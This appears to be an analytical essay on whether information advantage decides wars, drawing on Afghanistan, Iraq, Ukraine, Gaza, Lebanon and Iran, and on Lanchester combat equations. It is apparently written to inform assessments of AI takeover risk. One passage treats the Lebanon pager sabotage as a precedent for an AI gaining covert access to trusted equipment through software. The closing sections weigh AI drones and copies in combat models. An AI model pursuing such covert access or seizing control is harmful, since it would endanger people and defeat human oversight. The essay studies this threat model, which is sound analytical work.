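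The best available remedy is to record specific behaviour that an inspector could have checked before the battle, such as whether crews dug their tanks in below ground level or how many rounds each soldier fired in training the year before. Biddle tried to do this in his later studies of Afghanistan and Iraq, stressing that his findings rested on particular techniques rather than an overall grade for each army. This method takes much more work per battle, so nobody has applied it to hundreds of them.

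### Afghanistan, 2001 to 2002

The war in Afghanistan at first seemed to support the other side of the argument. American bombing began on 7 October 2001, and within about two months the Taliban had lost every major city. In *Winning With Allies*, Andres, Wills and Griffith (2005) calculated that about fifty special forces soldiers, working with Afghan allies and aircraft, did what planners had thought would take 50,000 American ground troops. They thought this "Afghan model" would be useful in many other countries and that later fighting in Iraq supported their view.

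The bombs had improved since 1991, and pilots could now give many of them a satellite-navigation coordinate and fly away. But pilots still needed targets, and Malkasian explains in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* how the Afghan allies provided them. The Taliban had to gather their forces to stop the advancing Afghans, which made them easy to bomb. If they had scattered to avoid the bombs, they would have had too few fighters in any one place to hold a town. An army facing only aircraft can hide because it doesn't have to gather to stop a ground advance.

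Biddle (2002), in *Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare*, agreed that the combination had been deadly but disputed how widely it would work. He thought the campaign resembled an ordinary twentieth-century war in which one side had unusually heavy fire support, rather than a revolution or a fluke. The Afghan Taliban used cover poorly and suffered terribly from air strikes. Al Qaeda's foreign fighters were better trained and soon learned to hide, so ground troops still had to defeat them at close range. At Bai Beche in early November, defenders in old trenches survived two days of bombing before Afghan cavalry overran them.

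The practical disagreement is about the quality of the allies. Biddle argued in 2002 that special forces and precision bombs could not guarantee a similar collapse without local troops roughly as good as the enemy's. In *Allies, Airpower, and Modern Warfare*, his answer to Andres and colleagues, he again found that the model applies more narrowly than its supporters claimed. Time's *What We Learned in Shah-i-Kot* gives some support to that view, reporting that the model had worked well at the major cities but less well against al Qaeda in the Tora Bora mountains in December.

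Both sides accept that ground troops make aircraft more effective. Andres and colleagues think fairly modest troops are enough, because the bombs make up for much of what they lack. The fall of the cities supports their view, while the fighting against al Qaeda supports Biddle's. There were too few battles, against too few kinds of enemy, to say exactly how good an ally's troops have to be.

American forces did much of the ground fighting themselves in Operation Anaconda, which began on 2 March 2002 in the Shah-i-Kot valley. The operation is one of the best tests of what sensors can find, because the Americans had two months to prepare and the area was small. Biddle reports that they pointed every available surveillance system at a square about ten kilometres on each side, but found fewer than half of the al Qaeda positions that troops later identified on the ground. Most of the fire the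 Americans received came from positions they had not detected beforehand.

The troops expected a three-day battle against a small, surprised enemy. According to *Anaconda*, an article about why the planning fell short, the enemy was five to ten times as large as expected. Its fighters were concealed and had aimed their heavy weapons at the likely approaches and helicopter landing zones. They had no satellites, but they could work out the landing zones from the shape of the valley.

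Sensors were only part of the problem, because some of the missing information was already available in a larger estimate that the planners did not adopt. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that US Central Command had estimated several hundred enemy fighters in the wider region, or even 1,000. The order for the operation put the number in the valley at 125 to 200. The Americans would then have outnumbered the enemy seven to one, but the two sides turned out to be about equal. Major General Franklin Hagenbeck, who commanded the operation, later said that probably only about half of the intelligence had been right.

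Eight Americans died, seven of them around a single ridge on 4 March, and about 80 were wounded. The United States still took the valley after about two weeks of fighting and heavy bombing. Hiding let a lightly armed force survive the opening strikes and hurt its attackers, but it wasn't enough to hold ground against an enemy that could keep sending more aircraft.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

That summer the US military staged Millennium Challenge, the war game in which Paul Van Riper's opposing force sank sixteen American ships in a surprise attack. More than 13,000 people took part, some in real aircraft and vehicles and others in a computer simulation. Malkasian explains that the exercise was meant to test and prove the new concepts that had grown out of the revolution in military affairs. One was that precise strikes on a few critical points could make an enemy give in before his forces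 had been destroyed.

The American side began by knocking out Van Riper's communications towers and cables, expecting him to switch to satellite and mobile phones, which it could intercept. He sent messages by motorcycle courier instead, and used light signals to launch aircraft without radio. When the Americans demanded his surrender, he assumed an attack was coming and struck first. He fired more missiles at once than the fleet's defences could handle, launching them from land, aircraft and civilian-looking ships, and also attacked with small boats packed with explosives.

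The controllers then restored the fleet and carried on. Van Riper complained that they went on to order him to leave air-defence weapons where the Americans could destroy them and forbid him to fire at certain troop transports. He stopped commanding his side in protest. He thought the organisers had scripted an American victory after promising a free contest.

The command that ran the exercise replied that it was an experiment with many parts, and that ending it after a few days would have wasted the time of thousands of troops waiting to carry out their own trials. This is a reasonable explanation for refloating the ships, but it doesn't justify treating the later American success as proof that the concepts worked, because an opponent who must reveal his weapons provides only a weak test.

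Van Riper's sinking of the American fleet is weak evidence about how a real naval battle would go. Peacetime safety rules and shipping lanes had limited where the fleet could operate, so it sat closer to the enemy coast than a wartime commander might have chosen. Critics have also questioned whether small boats could have carried and launched all the weapons they had in the simulation. Van Riper's use of couriers is better evidence, because the next war involved real couriers.

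### Iraq, 2003

The coalition that invaded Iraq in March 2003 was smaller than the one in 1991 and had to advance hundreds of miles and take a capital city, yet its losses were again low, at about one soldier in 2,500, according to Malkasian. Officials and many commentators credited speed, precision and "situation awareness". Biddle and colleagues at the Army War College checked this explanation against 176 interviews with participants from both sides. Biddle concluded that American strengths were not enough to explain the low losses, and that Iraqi weaknesses had probably been necessary as well.

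The coalition's picture of the battlefield was good but far from complete. Parts of four Republican Guard divisions managed to move into the coalition's path after the war had begun. Iraq learned a fair amount without advanced sensors. Men in civilian clothes walked up to American units, counted the vehicles and walked home. Couriers carried the most important messages. Much of what the Iraqis needed to know required no spying, since the Americans were obviously going to Baghdad.

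Being able to see across a desert was of limited use in the cities, where fighters could wait until tanks were a street away. During two armoured raids into Baghdad, an American brigade drove through fire from all directions and killed an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 paramilitary fighters. Some British tanks in Basra survived seven to nine hits from rocket-propelled grenades. Armour saved many of the crews, which is evidence that technology mattered, but not that information did. The Iraqis also made the coalition's task easier by charging tanks in the open when they could have attacked fuel trucks.

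Iraqi troops also shot very badly. At Objective Montgomery, west of Baghdad, an American troop with seven tanks and six Bradleys met a Republican Guard battalion with 20 T-72s. The Iraqi tanks fired at least 16 rounds, some from only 800 to 1,000 metres, and missed every time. In the year before the war, the Guard's Baghdad Division had held only one live-fire exercise, with ten rounds per soldier. That training record could have been measured before the invasion, so it avoids the circularity problem.

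Saddam Hussein kept the Republican Guard out of central Baghdad, apparently because he feared a coup. His best troops fought outside the city, where American aircraft and tanks could find them most easily, while poorly trained paramilitaries defended the city itself, which was the best defensive ground in the country. Biddle compares this with a mock urban battle in which US Marines took about 100 casualties while defeating 160 defenders. If the Guard had fought half as well as those defenders in Baghdad, the coalition would have suffered far more casualties, though it would probably still have taken the city.

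Biddle partly acknowledges a gap in his explanation. He could not find any Iraqi unit in 2003 that used cover and concealment well, so he could not check whether such a unit would have inflicted heavier losses. Many Iraqis also did not want to fight. Of 520 soldiers in one battalion, 90 deserted before the bombing started, and only 150 were left when their commander surrendered. Better training would not have helped much if the trained soldiers had also deserted. The war is good evidence that the loser's condition mattered, but it doesn't let us separate the effects of poor skills from those of unwillingness to fight.

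The same interviews cast doubt on the claim that Iraq's bridges and oil fields survived because the attackers reached them too quickly for anyone to destroy them. The Iraqis had made little attempt to do so. Captured officers said they would have refused orders to wreck the port, which they regarded as the property of the Iraqi people. A determined Iraq could have wired the bridges in advance, connected the explosives to buried cables and given local commanders permission to act on their own. Iraqi engineers had wired Kuwait's oil fields in about a month in 1991, during the fighting. An attacker gains almost nothing by thinking faster when a defender already has his orders and is ready to set off the explosives.

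## What the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran show

In 2003 Iraqi scouts had to walk up to American units to count their vehicles. A Russian or Ukrainian soldier can now count enemy vehicles from a cellar several miles away, using a drone that may cost a few hundred dollars. Because both armies in Ukraine watch each other from the air almost constantly, neither has kept a large information advantage for long. Israel had a very large advantage in Gaza, Lebanon and Iran, and so did the United States when it attacked Iran.

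### Ukraine, where both armies can see

Ukrainian units share one map of the front through Delta, software that combines drone video, satellite images, sound sensors, intercepted signals and soldiers' reports. According to *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026), such data now moves fast enough for units to fire at a target within minutes, sometimes seconds, of finding it. Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister in 2019 and 2020, regards Delta as a version of the network-centric warfare that the United States proposed in the 1990s and never fully built. Russian military bloggers want their army to develop something similar, but Russia flies enough drones to see much of the same ground.

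By May 2026 the "kill zone", where drones threaten anyone who moves, had reached 15 to 25 kilometres from the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026). Neither army could gather enough troops or armour near the front for a large breakthrough. Russian soldiers mostly attacked in groups of one to three, creeping past Ukrainian positions and trying to assemble behind them. The two sides' positions were so intermixed that there was no continuous front line.

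Drones caused less than 10 per cent of casualties in Ukraine in 2022 and up to 80 per cent in 2025, according to The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). In September 2026, drones caused 32,739 of 46,230 Russian casualties, or about 71 per cent, according to official Ukrainian figures (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). The former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov put drones' share of strikes, rather than casualties, at over 95 per cent, but he was campaigning for an "army of robots" (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

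The official figures may exaggerate the drones' share. Ukrainian units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many as they can. Drones also film their own attacks, while most injuries from mines and shells go unfilmed. But drones would still be the biggest killer even if their true share were only half.

All this killing has moved the front very little. The analysis site Re: Russia estimates that Russia took no more than 5,000 square kilometres in a year, less than 1 per cent of Ukraine, and suffered more than 400,000 casualties. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia's advance then slowed from 13.2 square kilometres a day in 2025 to 2.9 in the first four months of 2026. *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* (Cole, 2026) reports that in October Russia lost more ground than it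 gained for the second month running.

Accounts differ on whether Russia or Ukraine gained ground overall in November. *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) cites an estimate that Russia made a net gain of just under 20 square kilometres. *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*, by the Ukrainian journalist Костенко (2026), reports that Ukraine won back 88 square kilometres and that Russia lost ground overall. Spread along the whole 1,200-kilometre front, 88 square kilometres would be a strip about 73 metres wide.

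The Russian and Ukrainian armies have both found ways to survive under observation. Russia jams the satellite signals that guide American-made rockets, which makes them much less accurate. Troops on both sides hang nets over supply roads to catch drones and put out dummy weapons to waste the enemy's ammunition. Before an attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers playing recorded voices behind Russian lines. According to *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025), dozens of ground robots then attacked elsewhere with drones overhead, and the Ukrainians took a section of trench without sending any soldiers across the line.

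Countermeasures can work well and still let too much through. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said in December 2026 that Ukraine shoots down 80 per cent of Russia's jet-powered attack drones, but he called the remaining 20 per cent "a bloody awful situation for us" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

### Whether drones have revolutionised war

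In Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), Biddle thought the first eighteen months of the war resembled earlier wars. Heavy tank losses, which many people took as a sign that the tank was obsolete, had also occurred in both world wars. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of the tanks they began with, while Germany lost 113 per cent of its opening stock in 1943, counting replacements, and Britain lost 98 per cent of its tanks in four days at Amiens in 1918. Biddle also estimated that Ukrainian artillery, helped by drones that found its targets, caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First. He saw this as a slow, steady rise, because soldiers had limited the effect of the new weapons by spreading out, taking cover and hiding.

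These comparisons miss part of what changed, because an army can keep its loss rate steady by giving up much of its freedom to move. An army that keeps its tanks 20 kilometres from the enemy will lose few of them, but it also can't use them to attack. A Ukrainian military spokesman said that by September 2026 Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults.

Biddle's artillery figure also dates from before drones became the main cause of casualties, but a similar calculation for drones supports him. Ukraine reportedly made and used 4 million drones in 2025. If drones caused 80 per cent of some 400,000 Russian casualties that year, they caused about eight per hundred drones, the same as Biddle's rate for shells. The comparison is very rough, because many of the drones were scouts or attacked vehicles, but it suggests that the average drone is not exceptionally deadly. Drones have mattered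 so much because they are cheap and plentiful, and because their pilots can look for a target after launch.

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Calcara, Gilli and colleagues extended Biddle's argument to the air. They studied wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, where many commentators had credited drones with transforming warfare. They found that drones were vulnerable to jamming and air defences, and needed skilled crews and expensive support. Drones also could not eliminate close combat, because troops on the ground could still hide. Skill mattered in the air as it did on land, but air forces depended more on technology than ground forces did.

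The war in Ukraine has supported their findings on the drones they studied, which were large and flew at medium altitude. A Ukrainian pilot quoted by Lawfare put the chance that Russian defences would shoot down an American Gray Eagle drone at 90 per cent. The study didn't cover the small drones that now cause most casualties, and these have weakened its claim that drones don't help the weaker side. Zagorodnyuk says that drone units make up 20 per cent of Ukraine's force and cause over 80 per cent of enemy casualties.

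*Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), from the Washington defence research centre CNAS, also judged that drones had changed the war gradually, because human pilots flew most of them, few were linked in broad networks, and their small size kept their effects local. The reasons about networks and range have since weakened. Ukraine made Delta compulsory for all units in August 2025, and by May 2026 its drones were hitting trucks more than 160 kilometres behind the front. CNAS also argued that neither side could gain a decisive edge while both kept adapting, and that argument has held up better.

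Zagorodnyuk argues that drones do amount to a revolution, because standard methods of attack have stopped working. For decades Western armies expected to move freely on the ground once their aircraft controlled the sky. Drones flying a few hundred metres up can now watch and attack an army even when its own jets control the air above. Zagorodnyuk thinks this favours the defender for now, whereas earlier revolutions mostly favoured the attacker. He agrees with Calcara and colleagues that drones haven't made attacking easier, but he thinks drones have changed warfare far more than they claim.

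Antonio Salinas and Jason LeVay used to believe that drones were revolutionizing war, but changed their minds. *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* (Salinas and LeVay, 2026) compares drones with medieval cavalry. Knights dominated battlefields largely because the states that had trained good infantry had collapsed, and lost that dominance when the Swiss trained good infantry again. Salinas and LeVay think drones are similarly effective because Russia can't coordinate tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft, and that a better army would keep moving and overrun the drone crews or force them to flee.

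The order of events partly supports them. Ukraine's 2023 offensive failed when artillery still killed more soldiers than drones did. Biddle, in *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum*, blamed the deep defences Russia had prepared by then, and noted that attackers have usually needed a shallow, unprepared or unwilling defender to break through. So drones didn't create the deadlock, though they probably help to maintain it. A massed attack might once have broken through positions as thinly manned as Ukraine's are now, but Russia can't gather the troops for one without losing many of them on the way.

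Nobody has tested whether a more skilled army would do much better, because no such army has fought under this many drones. Salinas and LeVay concede that they may have judged Russia too quickly by Western standards.

### What changed in 2026

The best evidence about skill comes from a Russian drone unit called Rubikon. In 2025 it attacked the roads that supplied Ukrainian troops, which helped Russia take the town of Pokrovsk after a 22-month campaign. Ukraine began hunting Rubikon's operators in August 2025, and Russia tried to expand the unit quickly. The Institute for the Study of War thinks the quality of its training and recruits probably fell as a result. By early 2026 Rubikon was much less effective, though it was still large and had plenty of drones.

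Russia also lost an important communications link. Around January 2026 it began fitting many of its drones with terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, so that pilots could steer them from much further away, as the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* explains. On 1 February SpaceX, a private company, cut off Russian users, ending part of Russia's advantage in a day. Some Russian drone crews had to switch to more visible antennas, which made the crews easier to find and kill.

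Ukraine gained ground in the south that winter. The institute thinks better planning contributed more than the cutoff, because the Ukrainian attacks had begun by 29 January. Ukraine had spent months destroying air defences, supply trucks and drone crews. It then concentrated drones over small areas (a Russian blogger counted 300 to 400 at once) and sent armoured vehicles through. In March some vehicles got 19 kilometres behind earlier Russian positions, which the institute says had been impossible in 2025.

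Better force employment seems to explain this, but Ukraine's equipment had also improved. A Ukrainian official said Ukraine had 1.3 attack drones for each Russian one. It also had a new American-made model, the Hornet, which Russian bloggers said jamming couldn't stop. The institute also openly wants Western governments to send Ukraine more help. It expects Russia to counter Ukraine's new methods eventually. By late autumn, neither army had broken through.

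Judging by the evidence from 2025 and 2026, Biddle underestimated how much drones would change the way armies fight. But neither side has won the war in Ukraine by seeing more. Being watched has made both armies slower and more cautious, and the side that planned better has gained a modest advantage.

### Gaza: close surveillance and a failed warning

Before October 2023 Israel closely watched Gaza, which is only about 25 miles long. Cameras and remote-controlled guns lined the border, drones flew overhead, and Israeli intelligence could listen to many of Gaza's phone calls. On 7 October Hamas and its allies broke through the border in dozens of places, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

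Hoffman, Ekici and Ruth note that Hamas first attacked some of the sensors, using drones against Israeli observation towers. But Israel's more serious problem was prediction. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's plan for such an attack more than a year earlier and had thought it too ambitious for Hamas to carry out. An Israeli army inquiry, published in February 2025, found that commanders had wrongly believed Hamas didn't want a full-scale war. More sensors would probably not have changed their minds. An AI system might have interpreted the same reports better, so the failure is stronger evidence against relying on sensors than against relying on computation.

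Israel then used AI to produce targets quickly. A system called Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Programmable Mutter's *AI is a bureaucratic technology. So is fighting war* quotes an investigation by +972 Magazine, in which an Israeli source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that the person was a man. +972 also reported that officers knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 people at one point, which would mean about 3,700 errors. The Israeli army disputes this account. It says that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examine each target.

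Lavender ended a shortage of targets, but nobody has shown that it improved the choice of targets. A system that finds suspects a hundred times faster also makes mistakes that much faster unless people check more of its work, and with Lavender they apparently checked less.

The hostages were harder to find than the suspects. In two years Israeli forces rescued eight alive, while negotiations freed more than 150. In December 2023 Israeli soldiers came across three others by chance and shot them, although one was carrying a white cloth. The rescue figures may understate what Israel knew, because even perfect knowledge of a hostage's location does not ensure that rescuers arrive in time, and commanders sometimes held back for fear that guards would kill the hostages. Guards did kill six in August 2024, when Israeli troops were operating nearby.

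Hamas kept many hostages in tunnels, which also protected its fighters. Israeli officials estimated the network was between 350 and 450 miles long, in a territory smaller than many cities. Israel spent two years searching, bombing and digging, but in October 2025 its defence minister said about 60 per cent of the tunnels were still there. Israel also spent a year hunting Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader in Gaza, with help from American intelligence. The soldiers who killed him in October 2024 were on a routine patrol and didn't know who he was.

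Israel had killed most of Hamas's senior commanders by the time a ceasefire began in October 2025. Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 Palestinian dead by the end of that year, and much of the territory was in ruins. Even so, Hamas negotiated the ceasefire, and its armed men were back on the streets within days.

### Lebanon: the strongest case for information

Israel's campaign against Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran supports, was much more successful. Hezbollah had started using pagers because it knew Israel could track mobile phones. Israeli intelligence used front companies to sell the group thousands of pagers with explosives hidden inside, and set them off on 17 September 2024. Hezbollah's walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed about 40 people, including children, and injured more than 3,000. Ten days after the first attack, an air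 strike killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in a bunker under Beirut.

Hezbollah had more rockets than most countries, but it never launched the huge bombardment that Israelis had feared. In November 2024 it accepted a ceasefire, although it had earlier refused to stop firing until the war in Gaza ended. This war came about as close as any recent one to a victory through information. Israel knew where Hezbollah's leaders were, could strike them, and disrupted the network they would have used to respond.

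Better sensors and computers explain only part of this. Spies had spent years getting into Hezbollah's supply chain. Hezbollah also made mistakes, as the Iraqis had in 1991. It bought thousands of devices from one source without discovering the explosives in them, and its leaders kept meeting in places that Israel had found. An enemy that used couriers, as Van Riper had in the 2002 war game, would have given Israel less to exploit.

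The ground fighting was also less one-sided. Hezbollah fighters in the border villages resisted Israeli troops for about two months after Nasrallah's death. The group kept many of its weapons after the ceasefire, and in March 2026 it fired on Israel again in support of Iran.

### Iran: two attacks in nine months

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Its agents had smuggled drones into the country, and these helped destroy air defences and missile launchers while aircraft bombed nuclear sites. The first strikes killed the chief of Iran's armed forces and the commander of the Revolutionary Guard, the force that protects the regime. Israel reported losing no crewed aircraft in 12 days of war. On 22 June, American bombers dropped fourteen of the world's largest conventional bombs on two nuclear sites, one of them deep inside a mountain.

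The attackers knew exactly where the main nuclear plants were, but uranium can be moved. Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and international inspectors could no longer confirm where it was after the attack. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the bombing had set Iran's programme back by months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Less than nine months later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, so the first attack evidently hadn't resolved the conflict.

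The second war began on 28 February 2026. American planners used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and suggests targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, nearly seven times as many as coalition aircraft hit on the first day of the 1991 Gulf War. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but it doesn't show how long anybody spent on each one, because many teams worked at once and planners had presumably prepared much of the list in advance. Still, checking every target carefully on the day would have required a very large staff.

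One of the strikes hit a school in the southern town of Minab and killed about 120 children. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and its building had once been part of the base. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. By 26 November the Pentagon had not published its findings.

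These explanations can all be partly true. If the target list was years out of date, a human planner using a paper map could have made the same mistake. But a planner with 20 targets has more time to check how old the information on each one is than a planner with 1,000. If officials ignored warnings, someone in the American system already had the right information, and collecting more would not have saved the children.

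The opening strikes also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had ruled for more than 36 years. President Trump urged Iranians to take over their government once the bombing was over. Instead, in early March, Iran's senior clerics chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to replace him. Iran kept firing missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and neighbouring countries. For weeks the danger of attack kept most tankers out of the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. The Islamic Republic was still in power when the two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April.

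Zagorodnyuk thinks Iran's drones exposed a weakness in Western air power. American and Israeli jets could fly over Iran fairly freely, but Iran still launched cheap drones at bases and oil facilities. Shooting one down often cost far more than building it. Although the United States has the world's best satellites, it and its allies began studying, and in some places adopting, the defence methods of Ukraine, which had started out by adapting hobby drones.

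### Where the wars agree and conflict

Israel did better in Lebanon than in Gaza, although Gaza was smaller, closer and more thoroughly watched than Lebanon or Iran. This suggests that victory does not depend mainly on the size of the information advantage. Israel did better in Lebanon partly because Hezbollah relied on a few leaders and on equipment that Israel had sabotaged, and partly because Israel demanded less, so Hezbollah could stop firing and survive. In Gaza, Israel's stated aim was to destroy Hamas, which gave Hamas little reason to give in and a strong reason to keep its hostages.

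Killing leaders also had different results against Hezbollah and Iran. It helped push Hezbollah into a ceasefire within two months, but Iran replaced its supreme leader in less than two weeks. States usually have rules for replacing leaders, and Iran also had factories, a large army and a coastline on the Strait of Hormuz. An attacker that plans to win by removing a few people needs to know how much the organisation depends on them, which is harder to observe than their location.

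Modern sensors seem to have favoured defence in Ukraine and attack in Iran. Constant surveillance has made it very hard for either side to advance in Ukraine, yet Israeli and American aircraft attacked targets across Iran with few losses. The most likely reason is that both sides in Ukraine can see each other's forces, while Iran lost much of its air defence at the start of the war. Israel and the United States also never tried to occupy Iran. If they had, their troops would have faced thousands of cheap drones, and the war might have become more like the one in Ukraine.

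In each of these wars, better information made it easier to kill particular people and destroy particular buildings. It did much less to help the attacker govern territory, find things the enemy had moved underground, or make the survivors obey. For an AI takeover, the campaign in Lebanon is the most worrying precedent, because it depended on secret access to equipment the victims trusted. A capable AI system might get similar access through software, without years of work by spies. But even after its success there, Israel still faced an armed enemy across the border, and lasting control by an AI system would require more than that.

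## How much knowing the enemy's position is worth in combat models

The better-informed side in a real war usually has other advantages too. In Lebanon, for example, Israel had spied for years but also controlled the air. A combat model, which is a set of equations for how quickly two forces destroy each other, lets analysts change what one side knows while keeping everything else the same. The results depend heavily on the assumptions. In the best-known model of an ambush, an information advantage can make up for being outnumbered twenty to one in a small battle but only two to one in a larger one.

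### When both sides can aim

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published the most famous combat equations in 1916. They describe two forces that can see and shoot at each other. As Atkinson and colleagues explain, everyone is in action, aims at a live enemy, knows when that enemy is out of action and quickly finds another. Suppose *R* red soldiers are fighting *B* blue ones. Each red soldier puts *r* blue soldiers out of action per minute, and each blue soldier puts *b* red ones out of action. Then:

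- Blue's losses per minute = *r* × *R*
- Red's losses per minute = *b* × *B*

Dividing one equation by the other and adding up the losses over the whole battle shows that the two sides wipe each other out when *r* × *R*² equals *b* × *B*². Otherwise, the side with the larger product wins. A force's fighting strength is therefore its lethality times the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because an extra soldier adds to his own side's fire and gives the enemy one more target to destroy. If 1,000 soldiers fight 1,000 equally lethal enemies who arrive in two separate groups of 500, they should beat both groups with about 707 survivors.

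Hughes (1992) notes in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* that J. V. Chase, an American naval officer, had derived much the same result in 1902, in a paper that stayed confidential for seventy years.

Burdette's team at RAND used this "square law" in its 2026 report to weigh quality against quantity. According to ScienceBlog, Germany's Me 262, the first jet fighter in service, was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. Three times as many Mustangs would have cancelled that advantage, because three squared is nine. In another ScienceBlog example, 300 superb robot fighters, each nine times as lethal as its opponents, face 950 cheap ones. The 300 are as strong as 900 of the cheap aircraft, so the 950 win with about 304 left.

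The RAND team thinks AI will make large numbers of aircraft more affordable, because an aircraft without a pilot needs no ejection seat, life support or flight training. It estimates that a Chinese J-20, a modern crewed jet, would cost 4.7 times as much as a robot fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. Three of the robots would cost about 64 per cent as much as one J-20.

This argument depends on the square law holding in air combat, and it may not. Horwood, MacKay and Price compared the law with data from various air campaigns and found that it did not fit, but that attack and defence differed consistently. If a force's strength were only proportional to its numbers, cancelling a nine-to-one edge would take nine times as many aircraft. Nine of the robots would cost nearly twice as much as one J-20, and the 300 superb fighters would destroy all 950 cheap ones and lose about 106.

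Under the square law, a side's numbers also include only the people and machines that are shooting. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of AI copies would add nothing to those numbers unless they had weapons to fire, though they might make the existing weapons more lethal. Doubling the lethality of every weapon has the same effect as having 41 per cent more weapons, since 1.41 squared is about 2.

Taylor (1980), in *Lanchester-Type Models of Warfare*, describes a model by T. S. Schreiber in which both sides know every enemy position at the start and nobody moves. The only information that differs between the sides is whether they find out which targets they have already destroyed. A side that never finds out keeps shooting at wrecks, so always finding out helps a side as much as having 41.4 per cent more troops would.

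Partial knowledge brings most of this benefit. Under Atkinson and colleagues' formula, a side that can't tell live targets from dead ones needs 41 per cent more troops to make up for it. If it can direct half of its fire only at live targets, it needs 11 per cent more. Taylor points out that Schreiber's result is rough, because real units move and damage to headquarters and radios would make a side's information worse as the battle went on.

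### When one side fires blind

Knowing where the enemy is in the first place can be worth far more. In *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962), Seymour Deitchman tried to explain why regular armies needed such large forces to beat guerrillas. According to Taylor, the wars since 1945 suggested that an army needed more than ten soldiers for every guerrilla.

Guerrillas had often won with groups no larger than the army's, which aimed fire on both sides couldn't explain. Taylor gives the example of guerrillas with a quarter of the army's total numbers and half its firepower per man. In a war of many small battles with aimed fire, they would need eight times as many men as the army in each battle to break even. Deitchman's explanation was the ambush, in which hidden guerrillas aim at soldiers in plain view, while the soldiers can only fire into the area where the guerrillas might be.

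Call the informed force *I* and the blind, or uninformed, force *U*. Suppose they have equal weapons, everyone fires *k* shots per minute, and every aimed shot kills. A blind shot kills only if it happens to land on someone. If one hidden soldier fills a fraction *p* of the searched area, the chance of that is *p* × *I*. So:

- The blind force's losses per minute = *k* × *I*
- The informed force's losses per minute = *k* × *U* × *p* × *I*

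Dividing the second equation by the first shows that the informed side loses *p* × *U* soldiers for each blind soldier it kills. This price falls steadily to zero as the blind force shrinks, so its average over the battle is half of what it was at the start. Killing the whole blind force therefore costs *U* × *pU*/2, and the two sides break even when:

*I* = *p* × *U*² / 2

If a hidden soldier fills 1/10,000 of the searched area, this becomes *I* = *U*²/20,000. Against 1,000 blind soldiers, the informed side at first loses one soldier for every ten it kills, and over the whole fight it averages one for every twenty, so 50 informed soldiers can match 1,000 blind ones. Against 10,000 blind soldiers, it at first loses one for every one it kills and averages one for every two, so it needs 5,000 soldiers, which is half the blind side's number instead of a twentieth.

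| Blind force | Informed force needed to match it | If it locates targets half as fast | If it spreads out as it grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 400 | 100 |
| 5,000 | 1,250 | 2,500 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 500 |

If the informed side locates targets half as fast, it needs twice as many soldiers, because each blind soldier lives twice as long and fires twice as many shots.

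Taylor works through a smaller ambush with less accurate shooting. Two men hide somewhere in an area of 1,600 square feet, each exposing about one square foot of his body, and each aimed shot has a one in ten chance of killing. The two men could in theory annihilate a force of 25.

### Why the advantage shrinks

If the blind side has ten times as many soldiers, it fires ten times as many bullets into the same area, so each soldier on the hidden, informed side survives about a tenth as long. The informed side then has to kill ten times as many people in a tenth of the time, so it needs a hundred times as many soldiers.

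This happens only if the searched area stays the same size. In the last column of the table, each informed soldier keeps as much space as he had in the force of 50, so the area grows with the force and the advantage stays at twenty to one in every row. A larger force therefore weakens the informed side's advantage only if it leads to crowding. An AI system could presumably scatter small drones over a wide area more easily than it could scatter the data centres it ran on.

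In this example the area has room for 10,000 hidden soldiers, and the formula doesn't work for larger forces because they wouldn't fit. At 10,000, the formula matches them with about 14,100 blind soldiers, or 1.41 to 1. This is Schreiber's 41 per cent again, because every blind shot now lands where somebody is or was, and the only thing the blind side doesn't know is who is already dead.

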